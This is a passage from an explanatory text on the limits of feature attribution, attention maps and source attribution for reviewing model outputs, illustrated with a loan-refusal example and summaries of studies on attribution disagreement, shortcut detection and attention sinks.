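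- The family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in the ways under consideration near the input and to continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now let a reviewer use the attribution to decide between two possibilities, such as "raising this factor raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score". Call the rule's specificity the lowest probability, over all models for which the first possibility is true, that the rule picks the first. Its sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any rule,

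specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip, which uses no information about the model, already reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Like the table, the proof takes models with any two kinds of behaviour near the input and alters them further from the input until both have the same attribution. No rule based only on the attribution can then tell them apart. The same argument applies when a reviewer wants to know whether the output responds to a factor at all, as in many searches for shortcuts.

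This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce a model like B. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's response with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tables, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. The experiments used only neural networks, so they don't show how often the problem affects boosted trees.

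*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because no one should expect a simple list of scores to describe a very complicated model. Its own theorems show that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs include a single group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring such features as a group.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a factor, change that factor at random n times within the range of interest, rerun the model each time, and look for a change larger than some threshold. This never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real effect with a probability of at least

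1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs are enough for 92%. The cost rises exponentially when several features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

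Boosted trees have no limit L, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. But checking one particular change still takes only one extra run.

### When methods disagree

In the example with missed payments a and credit use b, several methods gave different scores for the same applicant, all of them correct. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* to find out how often this happens at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried when the most important features were different, came in another order or had opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

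The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news sentences and photographs. The methods generally agreed less on a credit data set with 20 columns than on a criminal-justice data set with seven. For the news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The photographs produced both extremes of agreement. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

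Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the tabular datasets, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs conflicted with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and the second measures how much each part contributed to the output. A reviewer who knows which of these they need can choose a method that measures it.

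Practitioners seldom choose that way. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. When participants saw a conflict, they picked Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input only 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were intuitions about the case, and 23% were a habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Choosing by intuition is especially risky for a reviewer, because the explanation that looks wrong may be the one that reveals a shortcut. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data.

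The same survey included a question about how people handle disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered any, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no answer and two used some measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, is based on these 14 people.

Agreement among attribution methods can also mislead a reviewer, because methods with similar assumptions can share the same error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) examined GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it processed film reviews. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, which make similar assumptions, ranked these features fairly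 similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed each feature slightly and measured how far the language model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The methods' scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the shift, and their correlations with its direction could not be distinguished from zero. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the scores explained a small classifier attached to the features, while the shift was measured in the language model itself.

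Even a single method can give conflicting explanations after a provider retrains the model. Suppose two columns carry nearly the same information, such as the share of credit in use and the number of cards close to their limit. Two equally accurate models can then rely on different columns. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. A faithful ranking has to reflect which column each model relies on, a stable one has to be the same for both models, and a complete one has to put one column above the other. If last month's chart ranked one column higher and this month's ranks the other higher, the officer should treat the two as a group before concluding that the company's lending criteria have changed.

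### Inputs the model never saw

Removal, LIME and the usual versions of SHAP all run the model on altered inputs, many of which could not occur in reality. Replacing some of one applicant's factors with another's can produce an applicant with ten years of on-time payments on a two-month-old account. Training doesn't determine how the model should respond to such an applicant. If the output falls, the cause may be that evidence was removed or that the new input is unrealistic.

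*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025), a study of shortcuts, provides a good example. It used 93,203 chest X-rays and trained networks to recognise five conditions, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When everything except the lungs was blacked out, networks trained on full images fell to about 0.5 or below on three of the five conditions. Networks trained on lungs-only images did well on lungs-only images, so the lungs did contain useful information, although a simple removal test on the first networks would suggest they contained almost none. The fall in AUC cannot show whether the first networks relied on other parts of the X-ray or the black surroundings disrupted their predictions.

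A network can also use the shape of the mask as evidence. The same researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina that showed only the optic disc, with the rest blacked out. They then slightly enlarged the visible area for only one of the two groups, healthy eyes or eyes with glaucoma. AUC rose to 1.0, so the size of the visible area was enough to separate the groups perfectly.

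One remedy, "remove and retrain", trains the model again with and without the parts that an explanation ranks highest, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. Krishna and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model, which many users of explanations lack. Retraining also means testing a different model, which may use evidence that the deployed one ignores. The conditional version of SHAP instead avoids impossible combinations of feature values, but it can assign importance to a column that the model never uses.

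For a single case, a realistic edit is often the better choice. To test whether "arrears" mattered in Alex's letter, the officer can rewrite the sentence so that it still reads like a letter, and run the system again. The new sentence could say that Alex has always paid on time. That adds good news as well as removing bad news, so a neutral version is worth trying too.

### Shortcuts that the reviewer does not suspect

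Supporters of feature attribution often point to cases where it exposed a shortcut, such as a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether it also exposes shortcuts to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They deliberately built shortcuts into networks, for example by adding a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty. Other shortcuts were stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to clean images and checked that at least 85% of the predictions switched to the matching class.

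The maps helped when the researchers knew about the tag and chose tagged images. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. None of the four methods reliably exposed the blurred background, which has no clear shape to highlight.

A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at a tagged image. On clean images, three of the four methods gave different maps for the network with the shortcut and a normal one. The similarity between the maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. But a viewer can't tell from a map of an untagged hand that the difference has to do with tags.

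False alarms were also common. When the researchers showed tagged images to normal networks, which ignored the tag, the maps often highlighted it. For dog photographs, the gradient map of a normal network was closer to the ideal "tag only" map (0.76) than the map of the network that used the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model without the tag, but until someone does, it is only weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

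The researchers also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about shortcuts. The maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had received a warning and used a different tool, which measures how much the model relies on a concept the user names.

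*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, contrary to the earlier work, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Both compare explanations from models with and without the shortcut. This can show that the explanations contain a signal, but a reviewer normally has one deployed model and no copy without the shortcut to compare it with. A provider is better placed because it can train several versions and test them on data from different hospitals or lenders.

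Developers can also build a model to produce innocent-looking attributions while it continues to rely on something it shouldn't.

### The right place for the wrong reason

Doctors often check a heat map by asking whether it marks the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods this way. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists provided a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 27% worse than the benchmark's, and 76% worse for lung lesions. It beat the benchmark on two of the ten kinds of finding. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were the hardest.

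Networks that detected a finding accurately could still produce maps that highlighted the wrong area. They recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.97, one of the highest in the study, but the brightest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network was relying on the wrong area or Grad-CAM was failing to show the area it relied on.

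A more recent study of lung cancer found better localisation. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines averaged 0.72 out of 1 across 912 images, and that the brightest point was inside the lesion 91% of the time. These results are only loosely comparable with those for chest X-rays, because the task, images and networks all differ, but they do show that poor localisation is not inevitable.

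But even a perfect overlap would show only where the evidence was. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and Sourget and colleagues cite two studies in which drains affected how models classified the condition. A map that highlights the affected side of the chest could reflect either the collapse or the drain. A model that relied on the drain would do very well in tests but could miss untreated patients, who need it most.

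The retina photographs have a similar problem. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the proportions inside the optic disc, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues found that the disc's apparent size affected their networks' output. A heat map centred on the disc would look right to any specialist, but it would look the same whether the network had used the proportions or the size.

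Other cues have no location to mark. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image. A map may then highlight the hip because most of the detail is there. A mark on the lungs also doesn't mean that the rest of the image played no part. Sourget and colleagues trained and tested networks on X-rays with a box covering the lungs, and the networks still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A classifier given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.60.

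Clinicians' ratings of heat maps have the same limitation. Clinicians reviewed 100 maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a recent chest X-ray model, and rated their clinical plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the score doesn't measure whether the maps look less plausible when the model is wrong. To find out whether the model is detecting the disease or the drain, someone has to test it on patients who have only one of them.

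### Evidence that is missing

Sometimes a model produces an output because something is absent. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested how well attribution methods handle this, using 100 pairs of sentences. In some pairs they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, and in others they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. The methods had to identify the internal features of GPT-2 Small whose activity had changed, rather than the edited words.

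For additions, SHAP ranked the changed features well above randomly chosen ones, with an AUC of 0.792. For deletions, the AUC was 0.520, barely better than guessing. Still, in 77% of the deletion pairs, the model's relative scores for "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion may spread its effect over many features, leaving each change too small to detect.

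The reference input may also contribute. SHAP compares each feature with its average activity, and most of these features are inactive most of the time, so a feature that has just become inactive looks normal. The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task, so its figures do not apply to Alex's bar chart, although the reference plays the same role there.

Tables usually record an absence as a value, such as zero missed payments. An applicant with no missed payments gets a bar in their favour if the reference is an average applicant who has missed some, but no bar if the reference is an applicant with a perfect record. An officer who wants to know whether a clean record helped should therefore check the reference before drawing conclusions from a missing bar.

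Missing information is harder to show in text, because feature attribution can only colour words that are there. If the officer suspects that the memo recommends refusal because the letter doesn't mention Alex's new job, attribution can't confirm it. The officer can test this by adding a sentence about the job to a copy of the letter and running the system again.

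## What does an attention map show, and when does it mislead?

Most feature-attribution methods need a reference input or many altered copies of the letter, but an attention map needs neither. A transformer computes its attention weights every time it runs, so a provider with access to the model's internals only has to save them. Each map covers only one step of the computation, even though it looks like a record of which parts of the letter the model used to produce "refuse".

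### From queries and keys to a map

An attention head receives a list of numbers for each position in the text. From each list it computes three shorter ones, using matrices learned in training: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position j that it has access to:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

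αᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ e^(sᵢₘ)

The head then adds up the values in these proportions:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

(A further matrix converts the sum into the format of the next layer. From here on, v includes that step.)

Suppose that a head attends to only three words of Alex's letter, "Dear", "arrears" and "repaid", with scores of 2.77, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 16, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

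The full attention map of a head is a table with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. The shading on Alex's letter shows only the row for the last token before "refuse", because a language model predicts each token from the position just before it. The model computes the logit of "approve" at that same position, so an officer who asks why the memo recommends refusal instead of approval gets the same shading for both answers.

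### Heads, averages and rollout

A developer who expects "arrears" to matter may well find a head that highlights it, since there are hundreds to choose from. Averaging over heads avoids that choice but can hide the head that matters. If one of 12 heads gives all its attention to "arrears" and the other 11 give theirs to "Dear", the average for "arrears" is about 8%.

Attention maps for layers after the first can also mislead because earlier layers have already mixed information from other words into each word's position. Suppose that in layer 1 the position of "repaid" gives a weight of 0.8 to "arrears" and 0.2 to itself, and that in layer 2 it gives all its attention to itself. The map for layer 2 shows only "repaid", although much of the information at that position came from "arrears".

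Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words. Let Wₗ be the attention table of layer l, averaged over heads, and I the identity table, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Rollout computes

Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

Rₗ = Aₗ × Rₗ₋₁, starting from R₀ = I

The identity table represents the residual connection, which carries each position's earlier content forward. In the example, layer 1 gives the position of "repaid" a mixture of 0.4 "arrears" and 0.6 "repaid". Layer 2 leaves this mixture unchanged, so the rollout map shows 0.4 and 0.6 where the raw map shows 0 and 1.

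Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They blanked out one word at a time in 2,000 sentences and compared the effects on the prediction with the maps. The rank correlation between raw attention and these effects was 0.29 in the last layer and slightly below zero in the third and fourth layers. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. Attention flow, a slower alternative, did about as well. It treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each word.

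The advantage almost disappeared on a more ordinary model, a compact version of BERT that classifies film reviews. On 100 reviews, the last layer's correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout assumes that every layer keeps exactly half of the old content and that a weight measures how much information moved, but neither is necessarily true. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also notes that rollout gives the same picture whichever class scores highest. The study did not apply rollout to Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer whose attention works within small windows and doesn't collect the evidence at a single position.

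Rollout is even less suited to the type of model that wrote Alex's memo. A language model that writes text attends only to earlier tokens, so the first tokens have more chances to receive attention than later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both of their methods favour these early tokens unless someone corrects for it. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to six language models, three of which generate text. The maps concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart.

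### A high weight can go with a small contribution

The sum that a head computes has two factors, the weight and the value, and the map displays only the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of their product. With value vectors of length 0.05, 2.0 and 1.0, the three words from Alex's letter come out like this:

| Word | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
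|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| arrears | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| repaid | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

"Dear" is by far the darkest word on the map but contributes the least. "Arrears" has less than a fifth of the attention weight of "Dear" but contributes more than seven times as much.

Mismatches this large are unusual for ordinary words. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the lengths of value vectors within a head usually varied by about 22% around their average, so among ordinary words the weight is a fair guide to how much each word contributes to the head's output. The weight is a worse guide for markers and punctuation. BERT puts a marker between two passages of text, and that marker often gets a very high weight. But the higher its weight, the shorter its value vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Frequent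 words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones but no lower weights, so a map tends to overstate the contribution of words like "the".

Attention maps can also mislead pathologists who review tissue slides. Most networks can't process a whole slide image at once, so software cuts it into patches, and an attention layer weights the patches to produce one prediction. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially, because the network's later steps don't simply add up the weighted patches. *CAR-MIL* (2026) adds that attention may concentrate on regions that merely tend to accompany the diagnosis. A pathologist who uses the map to decide which patches to inspect could skip the ones that determined the output.

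Pale patches can also mislead. If Alex's letter mentions a new job and the map leaves that sentence white, the sentence may still have affected the output, either because its value vector is long or because an earlier layer had already copied the information to another position.

### The dispute over whether attention is explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the best-known debate about attention maps. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this mainly on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, with one attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about news articles.

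The first expectation was mostly not met. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, attention and gradients usually scored between 0.2 and 0.5, and only about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. Comparing attention with the effect of removing words one at a time gave similar results. A much simpler network, which processes each word separately before combining them, scored between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the scores differed because an LSTM mixes information from different words. The numbers at each position can depend on every word in the text, but the map attributes them to one word.

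To test the second expectation, they shuffled the attention weights and often found that the prediction barely changed. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive both times. Records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic were an exception, because a few words in them were decisive and shifting attention away from those words did change the prediction.

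Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, and left the rest of the network unchanged. No trained model had produced those weights, so they were weak evidence of what a model might do. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 numbers give the same total.

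They proposed four tests for anyone who wants to use attention as an explanation:

- **Make all the weights equal.** If the model does as well without learned attention, its map has nothing to explain. On two sets of news texts, accuracy hardly changed (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms). On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Retrain from different random starting points.** This shows how much maps vary without anyone trying to change them. For short film-review sentences they were stable. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes the alternative maps for those patients less surprising.
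- **Give the weights to a simpler model that sees each word on its own.** On diabetes, this model scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 when it learned its own weights and 0.75 with the LSTM's.
- **Train a whole new model to make the same predictions with different attention.** This worked on all four data sets they tried, although the maps could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had.

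When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the simpler model the weights from the fourth test, its score on diabetes fell to 0.50. On film reviews it scored 0.70, compared with 0.91 with the original weights. They concluded that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that the substitute weights lack. This is good evidence that attention tends to pick out informative words, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, since a word can be informative for the task even if this model didn't rely on it.

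The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that very different maps can accompany the same prediction, so a reviewer shouldn't treat one map as *the* reason for an output. How easily this happens depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the fourth test to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not train models with different attention on those tasks. The two papers also studied small networks with a single attention layer, so their findings don't settle how to read one of the hundreds of heads behind Alex's memo.

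Developers can manipulate attention maps as well as feature attributions. Using the method from the fourth test, a provider could train a model to make the same decisions with an attention map that doesn't highlight Alex's postcode.

### Attention sinks

In many transformers, a few tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites earlier work which found that in LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, and other widely used models, the first token gets the most attention in as many as 98% of heads. In BERT the sinks are markers and punctuation, and in image models they are often patches of plain background. The survey stresses that high attention alone doesn't make a token a sink. The token must also carry little information, which nobody can tell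 from the map.

A common explanation is that softmax makes the weights add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to what the head does. Suppose a head detects dates and Alex's 900-word letter contains none. With equal scores, every word would get a weight of 1/900, and the head would add an average of the whole letter to its output. If the first token instead has a score of 10 and all the others 0, that token gets 96% of the weight. As long as its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that BERT's marker combines high weights with short value vectors fits this explanation.

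*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need attention sinks for tasks in which a model has to act only when a trigger token appears. In its experiment, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first position whenever it was not at the trigger. The researchers then replaced softmax with a function that turns negative scores into 0 and doesn't make the weights add up to 1. The new model did the task about as well, and its attention to the first position stayed near zero.

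In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced how the smallest GPT-2 model singles out its sink, using 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code. On average, tokens in the second half of a text gave 56% of their attention to the first position. This figure did not change when they erased the first token's identity, but it fell to 2% when they replaced the signal that marks the first position with the signal for the second. So in GPT-2, "Dear" would be dark because it comes first, and any other word in its place would be just as dark.

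Three parts of GPT-2 together produce the attention sink. The first layer turns the signal for position 1 into a few extremely large numbers. The matrix that computes keys carries these numbers into the position's key, which happens to align with a constant that the model adds to every query. Every position therefore gives the first one a high score, whatever either of them contains. Disrupting any of the three parts weakens the sink, but other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of them. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways, so a fix for one may not work for another.

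Translation models have sinks too. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied NLLB-200, a Meta model for 200 languages, as it translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Researchers often use this model's attention to see which English word each translated word came from. But 78% to 87% of the attention went to special tokens, chiefly the marker at the end of the English sentence, and only 9% to 17% went to actual words. The tags that identify the language had first caught the researchers' eye, but they took no more than 2%. (One passage of the paper puts the tags at 40% to 45%, which its own breakdown contradicts.)

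The most direct test of whether sinks matter to the output comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten of these models, using photographs in which the object asked about was small and its location known. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Seven models had strong sinks, and each sink's key pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the sink in the text. In four of the models, the researchers gave that key to eight random image tokens, which then received over 90% of the attention within the image.

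The researchers then removed the sinks in these four models by changing only that component of their keys. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer hardly changed. But the most-attended image token, which had never fallen on the object before, now did so in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. A person looking at the original map would have concluded that the model was ignoring the object, even though its answers were based on much the same information before and after the change. The sinks had received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of what the attention layer passed on.

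Gemma-4, a Google model family, was an exception. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the sink in the text, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output, so a provider can't assume that every sink is safe to ignore.

The experiment also doesn't show that transformers could work without any sinks, because the attention that Zhang and colleagues took from the image went back to the sink in the text. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) argue that sinks play an active role in language models by holding back information, which keeps uncertain tokens from drifting in meaning. If they are right, the 96% of attention that "Dear" receives affects the output by limiting what the head takes from the rest of the letter, even though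 the content of "Dear" is irrelevant.

### Repairing the map

Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, which corrects the most obvious error with little extra computation. In a German-to-English translation model, this matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone did. But length leaves out direction. Suppose three words contribute +0.30, −0.25 and +0.05 along the same line, so the output is 0.10. By length, the second word looks nearly as important as the first, although it pushed the output the other way. Cunningham and Cirone's measure also accounts for how far each contribution points in the direction of the output. They report that, across several language models and tasks, it was consistently better than attention-based measures at identifying the tokens that matter most to the meaning.

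Both corrections describe what happens inside an attention layer, and later layers may discard or reverse it. Gradients can connect the layer to the answer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses relevance propagation to give each head a relevance score, combines the scores with gradients, and traces the result through the layers. The map then depends on the class, so "refuse" and "approve" get different maps. Like Grad-CAM, the method doesn't show evidence against the output.

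Filtering is the simplest repair. Mutisya and Mugane delete the weights of markers, tags and punctuation and scale up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. This makes the map easier to read but can also make tiny weights look important. For example, the head that found no dates in Alex's letter put 96% of its attention on "Dear". If "arrears" got 2% and all the other words together got 2%, the filtered map would give "arrears" 50%, even though the head had found nothing. Mutisya and Mugane report that filtering nearly doubled a measure of how evenly the model spreads its attention, from 36.7% to 70.7%. But removing the largest weight makes almost any distribution look more even, so this doesn't show that the filtered map is more faithful.

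Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for their way of removing sinks, because they used the map to choose which part of an image a model should re-examine. When a model became uncertain, their software cropped the most-attended region and gave the model an enlarged copy. For one of the models with strong sinks, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across 28 combinations of model and test, adding the crop raised accuracy by 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the original. On models with few sinks, cleaning made almost no difference.

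Developers can also change the model. *CAR-MIL* trains a second set of attention weights that has to reverse the prediction while staying close to the first set, which pushes the model to concentrate its attention on patches that affect the prediction. It classified tissue slides about as well as other methods, and its attention was more reliable on artificial data where the researchers knew the right patches. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* describes a slide model whose prediction is an exact sum of contributions from the patches. A pathologist can then rely on the map to show how much each patch contributed to the prediction, but the provider has to choose such a design before training.

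### Retrieval heads and other hypotheses

Attention maps are most useful to people who treat them as a source of hypotheses. The best example is a group of heads that copy information from a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified these retrieval heads by hiding a sentence with the answer in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copied:

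score(h) = |gₕ ∩ a| / |a|

where a is the set of tokens in the hidden answer and gₕ the set that head h copied to the output. A head copies a token when its attention falls mainly on that token in the text just as the model writes the same token. Fewer than 5% of heads typically do this, according to *DySCO* (2026). The 2024 study found that these heads affect tasks that require precise recall more than other heads do, and it links their activity to whether a model keeps to its input or makes things up.

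For Alex's memo, a retrieval head might show where in the bank statements a figure came from. But *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the score used to identify these heads can miss ones that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage, and that heads selected by copying in one kind of text often don't carry over to another. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the heads doing the retrieving change from one token to the next. Switching off the heads active at a given token badly damaged performance, and other heads did not compensate. A display that always shows the same few heads will therefore miss some of the copying.

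This research is more convincing than a coloured letter in an attention map because it intervenes on the model. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) shows how to do this carefully. The researchers used one set of inputs to pick out the heads that seemed to fetch the next item in a list, then switched them off on a different set. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. Switching off the selected heads did more damage, so the effect was not just from breaking part of the network.

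Testing can also rule out a plausible explanation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigated why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. One hypothesis was that the model attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "Do not". On the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word did get more attention than "Do not", but this was equally true when the model succeeded. The forbidden word's average share of attention was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, while "Do not" got 0.006 in both. Someone who saw only the failures would have thought they confirmed the hypothesis. A reviewer could not have used a map of these averages to tell wrong outputs from right ones, although averaging over heads could hide a few that behave differently.

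Directing more attention to the evidence doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. When Zhang and colleagues moved attention from the sinks to the rest of the image, the object in question received up to 2.6 times as much as before, but accuracy stayed the same.

A provider that wants to show loan officers where a memo's figures came from could look for suitable attention heads using its own loan files, then check on other files that switching those heads off makes the memo lose or garble the figures. Attention can also help predict which source passages influenced an answer, provided someone checks the predictions by removing the passages.

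## How can an output be traced to its sources?

An attention map describes the model's own computation. Source attribution gives the reviewer something outside it to open, such as a policy, a web page or a training document. In Alex's memo, the sentence that rules out increases above 80% credit use links to a paragraph of the lending policy. That link can seem to answer three different questions:

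- Does the sentence follow from the paragraph?
- Did the paragraph change what the model wrote?
- Which training data lie behind the sentence?

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. An ordinary citation implies that its source does both, as *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) argues.

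### Support without use

Suppose the memo contains two sentences with citations. One explains that an annual percentage rate includes fees as well as interest, which the model knows from training. The other gives the lender's 80% rule, which appears only in the lender's internal policy. Log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), show how much each cited passage changed the probability p that the model would write the sentence:

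| Sentence | Log-odds without the passage | Log-odds with it | Change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual percentage rate | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 95% to 96% |
| The 80% rule | −2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 12% to 95% |

Each cited passage supports its sentence, and the two citations look the same in the memo. But the model would almost certainly have written the first sentence without its passage, whereas the second depended on its passage.

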